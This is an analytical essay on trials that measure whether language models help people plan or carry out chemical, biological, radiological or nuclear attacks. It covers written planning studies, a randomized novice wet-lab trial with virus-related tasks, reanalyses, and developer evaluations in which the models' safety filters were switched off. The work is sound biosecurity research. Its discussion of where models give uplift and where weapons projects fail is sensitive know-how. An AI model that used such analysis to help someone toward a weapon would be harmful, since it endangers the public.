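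Everyone received a fixed scenario with an attacker, a target, a weapon and a budget, and wrote a plan for the remaining stages. In three domains the attacker acted alone with $7,500. The nuclear scenario involved obtaining and smuggling material on a budget of $75,000, not building a weapon. Gupta and colleagues divided the participants in each domain into three groups:

- Group A wrote a plan in six hours with only the internet, then returned on a second day to revise it for four hours with the model.
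- Group B wrote a plan with only the internet and did not return.
- Group C wrote a plan with the model from the start and did not return.

Comparing group C's plans with the first-day plans of groups A and B shows how much the model helps someone create a plan, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift. Comparing group A's two versions shows how much it helps someone revise an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift.

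A model's help with creating a plan can easily differ from its help with revising one. Someone who starts with the model may let it choose the whole approach, for better or worse. Someone who already has a draft may use the model only to tidy it, leaving a fatal mistake in place, or may have learned from a day of struggling what to ask. Creating a plan is closer to the situation of Colin, who would otherwise start with nothing, and revising one is closer to Marta's.

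The design measures how much the model helps people create plans better than how much it helps them revise plans, because group A's second versions benefited from four more hours of work as well as from the model.

In the chemical, biological and radiological domains, security specialists gave revised plans a 28% or 29% chance of getting the weapon to its target, compared with 17% to 21% for plans created with the model. Technical specialists saw no such advantage for revised plans, and in the radiological domain they rated them lower, at 17% compared with 28% for created plans. Perhaps the extra hours helped people think through the practical side, while having the model at the start helped more with the science, but this is only a guess because the figures come from different people's plans.

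A gain counted as material uplift in the study only if it was statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction and was at least 10% of the measure's range. A gain on a single measure, such as the accuracy of one stage, was enough, but it had to meet both conditions for creation and again for revision.

Requiring both kinds of help does not match real misuse well, because an attacker needs only one of them. Suppose a model raises the estimated chance of success from 10% to 25% for new plans but only from 10% to 16% for revised ones. The rule would find no material uplift because the second gain is too small, even though an attacker could use the model from the start.

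The model's uplift exceeded the threshold in the radiological domain but not in the chemical, nuclear or biological domains. Elsewhere the paper describes the radiological result as slightly above the threshold, and its discussion stresses the model's help in creating plans, especially their technical parts. In the chemical domain, the model's help with revising the operational parts of plans came near the threshold, but it gave no measurable help with the science. The biological domain gave the least cause for concern, although most other uplift trials have studied biology.

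But the model gave expert-level instruction in all four domains. Experts rated the instruction in model-assisted plans on a four-level scale, and the model qualified as expert-level in a domain if at least 10% of the sample matched what an experienced teacher with a doctorate would provide. The share was 69% in the chemical domain and 68% in the radiological domain. The instruction was about equally good in both, but the model improved plans enough to count as uplift in only one of them.

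A model can give expert-level instruction in chemistry without providing uplift. The test for expert-level instruction rates what the model writes and has no control group. If a search engine leads people to equally good chemistry, the model's lessons add nothing. People may also ignore good advice, or the weak part of their plan may be something the advice did not cover. Gupta and colleagues did not establish which of these explains the chemical result, but they concluded that expert-level instruction is now to be expected of such models rather than a sign of uplift.

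They also checked whether model-assisted plans were reliable enough to be dangerous, using the success rate of real plots as the threshold for each domain. Plotters used their weapon in 3 of 42 known radiological plots, or 7%. The experts estimated that model-assisted radiological plans had an average 23% chance of success, so that domain exceeded its threshold. For chemical plots the historical rate is 55%, and the model-assisted plans reached only 11%. But past failures lower the threshold, so a domain can exceed it because earlier plotters were incompetent. This test has no control group either, so plans written with the internet alone might have exceeded the same threshold.

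### How far to trust the experts' scores

Three of the four trials had experts score written work, and each combined the scores differently. OpenAI's graders gave no credit for later steps in a section if the participant had missed an early one, because in reality the work would have stopped there. Walsh objected that someone who made one early mistake and got everything else right would score about the same as someone who knew nothing. OpenAI's rule makes sense for predicting whether a plan would work as written, but Walsh is right that it discards information about who might succeed after correcting a mistake.

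RAND's geometric mean can give a plan that can't work the same viability score as one that might work after heavy repairs. A plan with impossible biology (a score of 1) and flawless operations (a score of 9) has a viability of 3, the same as a plan that scores 3 on both. If the scale had started at 0, the impossible plan would have scored 0.

Gupta and colleagues asked the experts to score each stage separately, as if all earlier stages had succeeded. These scores show which stages a tool helps with. To estimate whether the whole plan would work, the experts had to combine the stages in their heads.

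For biological plans created with the model, technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and security experts put it at 21%, although both panels had read the same plans and were estimating the same event. Presumably each panel noticed the obstacles in its own field and underrated those in the other. Gupta and colleagues used the lower average for their reliability test. That is sensible if each panel sees only some of the obstacles, but with an eightfold disagreement, neither number can be taken literally.

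Individual experts also disagreed. The trial used an extra grader only when two estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points, which is three times the rise that counts as material under the rule. Much of this disagreement averages out over dozens of plans. The disagreement makes a trial less sensitive, but it doesn't favour either group as long as the graders don't know which plans had help from AI.

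It is hard to hide from graders which plans had AI help, because AI changes how people write. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average, contained step-by-step lists more often and were slightly less clear. An experienced grader may recognise the style, and other graders may mistake length and neat structure for quality. Amazon's staff removed obvious giveaways, such as a remark that the model had suggested something, but could not remove the style. Researchers could ask graders to guess which plans had AI help and check how often they were right, or have someone rewrite every plan in the same plain form before grading.

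Questions with an answer key, like most of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, avoid these problems. But they are less like a real project, in which nobody provides a list of ten statements that includes the right ones.

### From a better plan to a finished project

A plan can fail because it is wrong or because the person cannot carry it out, and written trials measure only the first kind of failure. Walsh thought RAND and OpenAI had both overstated their results, because RAND had tested planning, OpenAI had tested access to information, and neither had tested whether anyone could make a weapon.

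Suppose 10% of people can write a workable plan without AI and 30% can with it. If 5% of those with a workable plan can carry it out in either case, the share who finish the project rises from 0.5% to 1.5%. Both shares triple, so the trial's risk ratio for planning is the same as the risk ratio for finishing.

That calculation assumes that the people who gained a plan from AI are as able to carry it out as those who never needed help, which is probably false. Someone who can write a sound plan alone has usually done related work, and that experience also helps in the lab. If the original 10% still have a 5% chance of carrying out their plans but the extra 20% have only a 0.5% chance, the share who finish rises by only a fifth, from 0.5% to 0.6%, even though the share with a sound plan has tripled.

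Some evidence suggests that the obstacle is often carrying out a plan rather than writing one. OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how much dangerous information they could find with a quick search, yet bioterrorism remains rare. RAND counted 36 attacks with biological weapons among more than 209,000 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. OpenAI inferred that the bottleneck is more likely to be laboratory access and practical expertise than information. The rarity of attacks is weak evidence for this, because it could equally mean that hardly anyone wants to carry one out. But if the inference is right, better plans alone would give attackers little help.

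A better plan could still matter a great deal to someone who has the practical skills and lacks only a sound design. It could also save a capable group from spending years on an approach that could not work. A competent reviewer might have told Aum Shinrikyo's biologists early on that their product was useless, if they were willing to listen.

Written trials can also underestimate what AI adds, because participants don't carry out their plans and so can't use the model to diagnose failures. A flaw that earns a plan a low score may become obvious on the first day of real work, and a person with a chatbot's help may fix it that same day. RAND's null result therefore leaves open how much the same chatbots would have helped someone already doing the work, which only a trial with physical tasks can measure.

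## Trials in a working laboratory

In June 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began the largest public test of whether AI helps novices do hands-on biology. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience and attempted tasks like those involved in making a virus. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026.

Earlier laboratory studies were much smaller. Hong and colleagues cite work by Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Los Alamos. They describe such studies as rare, and as short, limited to ten people or fewer, or both. In the Los Alamos pilot, the AI group's advantage on the first attempt came mostly on the second of the three days. Three of the AI group's five members succeeded that day, compared with one of the four people still going in the control group.

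In an early version of the pilot's set-up, volunteers could talk to the model and show it video, but the model kept telling them to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Text-only advice from o1 seemed to solve that problem, but Romero-Severson and colleagues report that its long answers slowed some people down. Staff offered help to anyone who got stuck, for instance with wording a prompt, so the results don't measure the AI's help alone. The control group's final total is also doubtful. The paper gives it as three of five, but one success on the first attempt and one more on the second make two. A total of two would make the risk ratio after both attempts 2 instead of 1.3, though groups of five are too small for either figure to mean much.

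### The Active Site trial

Active Site advertised around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. It accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on practice in the relevant laboratory work. About 81% of participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so many of them knew more biology than Colin.

Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs before learning which group they would join. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the control group, using a public source of random numbers so that anyone could check the draw. Each person could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or 156 hours in all.

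The control group could use the internet, but firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including the AI summaries in search engines. They could read forums but could not post on them, or email or message anyone for help. The AI group had the same internet access plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally catch dangerous biological requests switched off. Two newer models became available during the trial, one of them four days before the end. Four members of the control group admitted using AI occasionally, but excluding them from the analysis changed none of the conclusions.

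Participants had five tasks. The warm-up was measuring tiny volumes of liquid accurately. The next three, the core tasks, were keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring an amount of genetic material. Participants were told what to achieve but had to find a method themselves, choose materials from an inventory that included useless ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked.

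Participants necessarily knew whether they had AI, but Hong and colleagues hid this from the people who scored the work. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes, and two couriers who did no scoring collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups together. Staff then scored the samples against fixed standards, mostly using instrument readings.

Hong and colleagues registered in advance that the primary outcome would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. They later lowered the standard for producing the virus, because the original one was unrealistic given the quantities of material they had supplied, and replaced the planned significance test with one better suited to small numbers. They made both changes before they knew who had AI, so they could not have chosen them to favour one group.

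The Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, and staff from several AI developers advised on its design. A finding that AI makes little difference would suit those companies. The blinding and the registered plan make deliberate bias unlikely, and the paper does not claim to show that the models are safe.

### Completion, speed and partial progress

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The table compares the results with the success rates the researchers assumed when planning the trial.

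| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with AI | Actual, internet only | Actual, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The AI group also did slightly better at the warm-up (82% to 78%) and at measuring genetic material (10% to 7%). The clearest gain was in cell culture, where the p-value was 5.9%. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was wider, at 80% to 63%, and the p-value fell to 2.5%. Both p-values come from tests for improvement only, and Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four individual tasks, arguing that each measures a separate skill. Even so, the evidence of a gain in cell culture is only moderate.

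DNA assembly was the only task at which the AI group did worse, and it largely decided the primary outcome. In the control group, nine people produced the virus, and five of them also assembled the DNA. In the AI group, 14 people produced the virus, but only four of them also assembled the DNA. With numbers this small, two more successes in the AI group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to about 1.2.

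Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates each person's skill and treats AI's effects on the different tasks as related, so that tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. For a typical task of this kind, the model gives a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that interval. The model gives a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all with such a task.

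The same model gives a ratio of 1.32 for completing all three core tasks, although the AI group did slightly worse on that measure. The estimate is above 1 because the model also uses the AI group's better results on individual tasks. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with every task, but the DNA results give some reason to doubt that it does. The researchers also ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The 1.42 is therefore a fair best estimate for a single task, but there is a real possibility that AI had no effect.

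The same few people tended to succeed at all three core tasks. Five members of the control group both assembled DNA and produced the virus, but only one or two would have done so if success at the two tasks had been unrelated. When success clusters this way, much of the help with individual tasks goes to people who will fail at another one. A 1.42-fold gain on each task therefore can't be assumed to nearly triple the share of people who finish all three, as it would if success at each were independent.

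People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues counted anyone who had not succeeded by the end as taking the whole period, so the six days reflect both faster successes and more of them. Participants worked on several tasks at once, so some of the time may have gone to other tasks. Half of the AI group had succeeded by about day 31, and half of the control group by about day 45.

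For many of these people, as for Marta, AI was probably a convenience. They would have managed cell culture without it a week or two later. The final gap of 14 percentage points is harder to classify. AI seems to have enabled some people to complete the task within the eight weeks, perhaps a fifth of those who succeeded with AI. With another two months, some people in the control group who failed would presumably have succeeded, and part of the gap might have closed.

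The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, all except the final step of DNA assembly. (Active Site's own summary gives 16 of 17, presumably because it counts the steps differently.) This count is weaker evidence than it seems because the steps are not independent. Someone who never starts a task misses every later step too, so a lead at the beginning tends to carry through to the end. A better analysis, based on how far each person got in each task, gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

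AI probably helped people start and make progress. It is much less certain that it enabled anyone to complete the whole sequence. The confidence interval for the primary outcome runs from AI reducing the success rate to a risk ratio of 2.62. If the true ratio were 2.62, at least 62% of the AI group's successes would have depended on AI.

### Why the trial could miss a large effect

The researchers designed the trial to detect a very large effect. With about 75 people per group, they would have had a 90% chance of detecting an increase in the completion rate from 18.8% without AI to 40.4% with it. Subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted lower rates, 12% without AI and 27% with it, but they also expected AI to more than double the rate.

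Hong and colleagues estimate that, with the actual success rate of 6.6% without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%. Its chance of detecting a tripling, to a rate between 17% and 18%, was 73%. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling.

The planners estimated the difficulty of cell culture without AI almost correctly, but the other two core tasks were at least three times as hard as they had assumed. They expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, because that task involves a lot of computer work, but it was the only task on which the AI group did worse than the group without AI.

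The trial gives a much better estimate of how many novices succeed than of the ratio between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's completion rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so the forecast of 27% was clearly too high for these models and participants over eight weeks. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. He adds that researchers used to disagree about how well novices do without AI, and that a later trial can now build on a measured figure.

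### What the laboratory supplied

Participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, so they did not have to obtain materials, set up a workspace or avoid attention. The tasks were also separate. Participants who attempted the virus task received ready-made versions of what they would otherwise have had to assemble, so a failed DNA assembly did not hold them back. In a real project, a flawed result at one stage would spoil the next. Active Site also simplified the DNA task and sent participants the results of certain laboratory tests within a day, which made mistakes easier to find.

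Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. Otherwise, hardly any participants reach the later segments, and researchers can't learn where the AI helps. Separating the tasks in this trial also made it safer. But completing all three tasks is far from completing a project, and Hong and colleagues caution that their results do not show that participants could set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process alone.

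Other conditions made the work harder than it might be elsewhere. Participants could not ask a friend, study at home or work more than four hours a day. Some might also have done better with more practice at using AI. Members of the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture. A photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Righetti thinks a trial like this could underestimate how much models can help someone who has had time to learn to use them, though he says nobody yet knows whether such trials give figures that are too high or too low.

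Hong and colleagues found no clear link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded at cell culture, and none for uploading pictures. This offers little support for the idea that people only needed to use AI more, though the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. Scores on a test of non-verbal reasoning predicted success, but previous experience of biology did not.

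Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. When asked at the end what had been most useful, both groups named YouTube more often than any single AI model.

### Designs that could not have worked

Most people in the AI group who tried to assemble the DNA failed, and at first the main obstacle seemed to be manual skill. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested materials. Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people finished the task, so at least 44 appeared to have the right design and still failed.

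In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published a different interpretation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans). The team went back through the chat logs and laboratory notebooks. Before any bench work, each participant had to choose the right pieces from a set and a suitable way to join them. Many participants whose requests counted as correct had asked for several pieces, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones.

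The team therefore classified people by what they used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 27 had used the wrong pieces and another four had used an unsuitable method. The other 29 had a design that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. Of the 48 people who failed, 31 had a design that would have failed no matter who carried it out.

Bad advice explains part of this. Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave wrong answers at this stage. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than people without it, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, another of the trial's senior authors, as saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". Anyone who failed only because of such an answer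 would be an Owen.

The models may not have caused all 31 bad designs, because some participants may have left out information that the model needed or misread a correct answer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 coped much less well with poorly written prompts than those of 2026, so the fault often lay with both a vague question and a model that answered it anyway. Classifying people by their last attempt can also be misleading. Someone could start with the right design, carry it out badly, blame the design and switch to a worse one. The notebooks would then show a bad design, although the original problem was manual skill.

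The 41% also does not come from a randomized comparison, because participants were randomized by access to AI, not by whether they chose a workable design. The 29 who chose one may have been more careful or better at reasoning than the other 31, which would also help at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether the others would have made another mistake even with a correct design, and say only that the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41%.

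If the other 31 had received a correct design and succeeded at the same rate as the 29, about 13 more people would have succeeded, raising the AI group's success rate from 16% to about 32%. If they had been half as likely to succeed as the 29, the rate would have been about 24%. We can't tell from these data which estimate is closer to the truth. Comparing either estimate with the control group's 18% would be unfair, because some of the control group presumably chose bad designs too and would also have gained from a correction.

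Comparing only the people with workable designs in each group would not solve the problem. Suppose each group has 100 people, of whom 40 are skilled and have a 50% chance of success at the bench, while the other 60 have a 10% chance. Without AI, 30 of the skilled people and 6 of the unskilled find a workable design. On average, 15.6 of these 36 people succeed, or 43%. AI then helps 24 more of the unskilled people find a workable design and changes nothing else. Now 60 people have one, and on average 18 of them succeed, or 30%. The number of successes has risen, but the success rate among people with a workable design has fallen because more of them are unskilled.

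In a new trial, researchers could give a correct design to randomly chosen participants and leave the rest to find their own. Comparing the two groups' results would show how much of the failure came from the design and how much from the bench work.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

The reanalysis bears on an older argument about whether the need for practical skill keeps amateurs from making biological weapons. Much of the case that it does rests on the history of weapons programmes. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the progress of these programmes depended less on money, equipment and written instructions than on whether experienced people could work together for years and pass on what they knew. In one of her cases, a Soviet factory received production instructions from an established military site but still took years to make them work.

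In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), Kathleen Vogel objects to threat assessments that assume biotechnology grows steadily easier for everyone as information and equipment spread. She studied how scientists first built a virus from its published genetic sequence, and found that the work relied on skills the laboratory had developed over many years, which the published method did not fully convey. Vogel later sat on the advisory board of the Active Site trial.

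The Hindustan Times also reports doubts from Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology at the University of Michigan, who says that unleashing a deadly agent takes more than putting genetic material into cells and hoping for a virus. According to the article, knowing why a delicate experiment failed and what to change next time is an essential skill that a textbook alone cannot teach.

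SecureBio replied to this line of argument in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that people use one term for very different skills. Drawing on about 60 years of laboratory experience among them and their co-authors, they arrange the skills by how long each takes to learn:

- Manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it.
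- Following a procedure from start to finish, or recognising a common failure, takes weeks to months.
- Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions takes months to years.
- Diagnosing a failure that nobody has written about takes years.

Jia and colleagues accept that the last kind of skill is a real barrier for novices. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, and that grouping all skills together makes the barrier look higher than it is. As evidence that ordinary people can learn the basics, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science awarded in the United States in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter an international competition in biological engineering each year, and amateurs working in community or home laboratories. They add that many procedures tolerate a fair number of mistakes.

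Most of those students had teachers, so their success is weaker evidence about someone working alone. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no supervisor. Without AI, 78% of them passed the warm-up, with half of the group passing within about three days, and 55% managed cell culture in eight weeks. Hong and colleagues had considered cell culture a skill that people normally learn from a mentor, because it involves sterile technique and judging cells' health by eye. They describe the success rate as much higher than anticipated, although it was close to their own planning figure. The result supports SecureBio's claim that people can learn some practical skills fairly quickly.

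The other tasks give that view less support, since fewer than one in five people completed any of them. The reanalysis complicates this, because many of the failures at assembling DNA came from a wrong design choice made before the bench work began. Choosing a design is closer to expert judgement than to manual skill, but a better model might solve that problem outright. If the historians' barrier consists partly of such judgements, that part may be less durable than the part that depends on manual skill.

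The two sides are also partly talking about different projects. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's cases are mostly organisations that wanted reliable weapons in quantity, and much of what they lacked was knowledge shared among many specialists. SecureBio is concerned about an individual who needs a simple procedure to work once. A programme could fail to produce a reliable weapon in ten years even if one of its technicians had all the skill that SecureBio worries about. The trial provides little evidence about shared expertise because every participant worked alone.

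If basic laboratory skills are easy to learn from videos and open guides, more people could do harm without AI than the historical studies suggest. That would raise the baseline and leave AI with less to add. YouTube was popular in both groups, which also suggests that AI has less to add. Uplift would be largest where a skill is hard to learn from public material but a model can still provide it, as it might by diagnosing a failed experiment. Jia and colleagues leave the effect of AI on these barriers to a later article.

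### Newer models

By early November 2026 nobody appeared to have published a laboratory trial of novices using that year's models, so the evidence about them is indirect. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in the trial, and they expect that future trials could find more uplift. That seems plausible for DNA assembly, where a correct answer at the start would have kept 31 people from working on a design that could not succeed. The models' improvement is weaker evidence about how much they would help people who had a workable design and failed anyway.

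Tests of the models alone are moving closer to laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Older tests mostly used charts and images selected for scientific papers, whereas everyday results are often ambiguous or contradictory. The new tasks come closer to diagnosing failures, but they have no human participants, so they cannot show whether a novice would collect the right data or follow the advice correctly.

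Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less with laboratory work than with other work. Professionals already have the basic skills that novices lack, so we can't infer directly from this how much Colin would gain.

The trial is missing partly because such trials are slow. According to METR, developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and four new leading models came out while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million. Righetti compares this with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two well-known sets of biology questions, and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money.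 Most of the cost is fixed, so once a laboratory has recruited its participants, adding a group with another model is fairly cheap. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that developers use before each release still predict what people can do.

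## Who is tested, and how much of the work the AI does

How much a chatbot changes depends on what its user can already do. Suppose a dangerous project has six steps: choosing an approach, obtaining supplies, setting up a workspace, doing the hands-on work, finding out why an attempt failed, and checking that the product works. Three people consider it:

- Tess sells insurance. She could obtain the supplies but can't do the other five steps.
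- Felix is a laboratory technician who is good at carrying out other people's procedures. He can do everything except choose an approach.
- Ingrid has worked in the field for twenty years and can do all six steps.

Suppose also that people always succeed at steps they can do, and succeed by luck 2% of the time at steps they can't. A chatbot raises that 2%. The table shows each person's chance of finishing as chatbots improve.

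| Chance that a missing step works | Tess | Felix | Ingrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (no chatbot) | almost zero | 2% | 100% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 20% | 100% |
| 50% | 3% | 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% | 100% |

A chatbot can only save Ingrid time. Felix needs help with only one step, so he gets the full benefit of every improvement in the chatbot. Tess needs help with five steps, and all five have to work, so a mediocre chatbot barely helps her, while a very good one helps her a great deal.

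The table assumes the help is equally good for everyone, which probably overstates Tess's chances. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Anthropic also reports that several expert testers of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, thought it helped users most with the subjects they knew least about, though one of them warned that people may not recognise mistakes outside their own field.

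### Novices or trained people

One reason to worry first about trained people is historical. The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had done doctoral work in virology, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Trained people may also do more damage if they succeed. As chatbots improve, they would also enable trained people before untrained ones. At 20% in the table, Felix is ten times as likely to finish as he was without help, while Tess still has no realistic chance.

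A trial would also detect Felix's gain much sooner. At that level, a trial with the usual 80% power would need about 45 people like Felix in each group, but roughly 25,000 like Tess. A developer that tested only novices could keep reporting null results while its models were already enabling technicians.

But there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill on a large scale. A country of 300 million people would have about 300 such people, but its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would probably include none. This assumes that biologists are as likely as anyone else to want to do it. The estimate also leaves out people like Felix, who has most of the skills but no doctorate.

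Both arguments can be right at different times. Suppose novices who would try the project outnumber people like Felix by 100 to one. When the chatbot makes a missing step work 20% of the time, it adds more than five times as many successes among people like Felix as among novices. When it makes a step work 50% of the time, it adds more than six times as many among novices as among people like Felix. Testing trained people would therefore give the earlier warning, even if most of the eventual danger came from novices.

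Novices can also learn. Jia and colleagues estimate that basic manual techniques take days or weeks to learn, so after a year of practice Tess might lack two steps instead of five. A trial that recruits complete beginners and ends after a few weeks doesn't test people with that much practice.

### Trials with trained scientists

Trained people are expensive to recruit, and they differ more from one another than novices do, since both a researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years of experience count as experts. Random assignment balances these differences between groups when there are enough participants. Researchers who have only a few can use a crossover design, in which each person does one task with AI and a matched task without it, and half of them use AI first. If people's scores on the two tasks correlate at 0.6, this design needs about a fifth as many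 participants as a comparison of two separate groups. But the tasks have to be equally hard, and the first must not teach people much that helps with the second.

Few developers had published any human trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven developers, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently leaves out OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, in which half the participants were biologists with doctorates. Anthropic has since reported several more trials in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models.

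In a task that recurs in these cards, biologists with doctorates but no weapons experience write a protocol for a difficult piece of virology. Graders score it out of 96 and check for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. According to Anthropic, participants averaged 8.4 critical failures with Claude Opus 4 in two days, 5.6 with Opus 4.5 in four days, and 6.6 with Opus 4.6 in three days. The shorter deadline may explain why the group using Opus 4.6, the newest of the three models, did worse than the group using Opus 4.5.

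The deadline also affects how well the control groups do. Anthropic reports that people with Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high as their control group, while people with Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as theirs. The Opus 4.5 control group had more time and did better than the Opus 4 control group. If Anthropic had compared people with Opus 4.5 to the Opus 4 control group, the ratio would have been about 2.4.

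In April 2026, Anthropic reported results for 12 experts with Mythos Preview, 10 with Opus 4.6 and six with only the internet. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group. The best protocol still had two critical failures, so by the trial's own standard Mythos Preview enabled nobody to write one that would succeed.

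Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 failures would be an important sign of growing capability. Mythos Preview would have met that threshold, but two months earlier the company had replaced it with a stricter one of 1.8. A good argument for the change is that, if the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, an average of 4.5 would leave only about one protocol in 180 without any, while an average of 1.8 would leave about one in seven. The share of protocols without a critical failure would be a more direct measure than either average.

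A second trial, reported by Anthropic in February 2026, tested creativity. Twenty molecular biologists with doctorates had up to 20 hours to design new biological workflows, one group with the model and the other with only the internet. The AI group scored about twice as high. But the graders did not broadly judge any plan highly creative or likely to succeed, so the higher score may not mean that any more plans would succeed.

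In June 2026, Anthropic reported significant uplift in chemistry after comparing seven chemists who had Claude Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. The control group was so small that one unusually strong or weak chemist in it could decide the result. If each chemist with the model is paired with each chemist without it, those with the model would have to do better in at least 19 of the 21 pairings to reach the 5% level on a one-sided rank test.

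Several of Anthropic's other exercises had no comparison group working without AI. In one, ten biologists wrote attack plans with Mythos Preview. In another, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced AI user, wrote plans with Mythos 5. Experts found serious gaps in all the plans. These results are some evidence about the quality of plans written with these models, but they don't show how much the models contributed.

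The exercise that Anthropic considered its strongest sign that Mythos 5 might replace scarce experts also lacked such a group. Six biologists, each working with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams outscored every specialist team, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalist teams would still have taken the top two places 20% of the time by chance. When Anthropic ran the exercise with Mythos 5.1, the two specialist teams scored slightly higher than the three generalist teams, although graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists'.

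Even a clear tie would not show that AI had closed the gap between generalists and specialists, because the specialists might have had no advantage on this task without it. To find out, Anthropic would need to test both groups with and without the model. Graders estimated that the plans from the first exercise would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI, and seven of nine participants in the second called the task impossible without the model. Nobody tested either claim, and programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI had saved them time.

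*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review, urges Anthropic to expand its tests with people and have third parties assess the risk independently. The largest gap is in laboratory work, where no published trial appears to have compared trained scientists with and without AI. Anthropic warns that success at writing protocols may correlate poorly with success at carrying them out.

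### Paid volunteers and determined offenders

Volunteers usually earn the same whether or not they finish, while an offender may care about little besides finishing. Low motivation probably reduces success both with and without AI, so trials may understate how many offenders would finish. They could overstate or understate uplift, depending on how it is measured. Suppose AI raises volunteers' success rate from 5% to 15% and offenders' rate from 20% to 40%. A trial would then overstate the risk ratio (3 for volunteers, 2 for offenders) but understate the gain in percentage points (10 for volunteers, 20 for offenders).

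Offenders can also persist for longer than a trial lasts, so help that would only save them time may appear to make a project possible in a short trial. A trial is likely to understate AI's help with late steps, because few volunteers get far enough to test it. Some offenders also give up quickly, whereas volunteers have scheduled sessions to attend, so a trial will mostly miss any effect a chatbot's encouragement has on keeping a discouraged person working.

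An offender who needs secrecy can't safely ask a colleague for help. If a trial lets its control group ask people, that group will do better than such an offender would without AI, and the trial will understate uplift. Active Site avoided this by barring participants from contacting anyone. But secrecy also makes AI less useful, because an offender may have to disguise questions or settle for a weaker model that runs privately. Volunteers in several trials had models without the usual safeguards and no reason to hide what they were doing, so these trials may overstate the help offenders would get.

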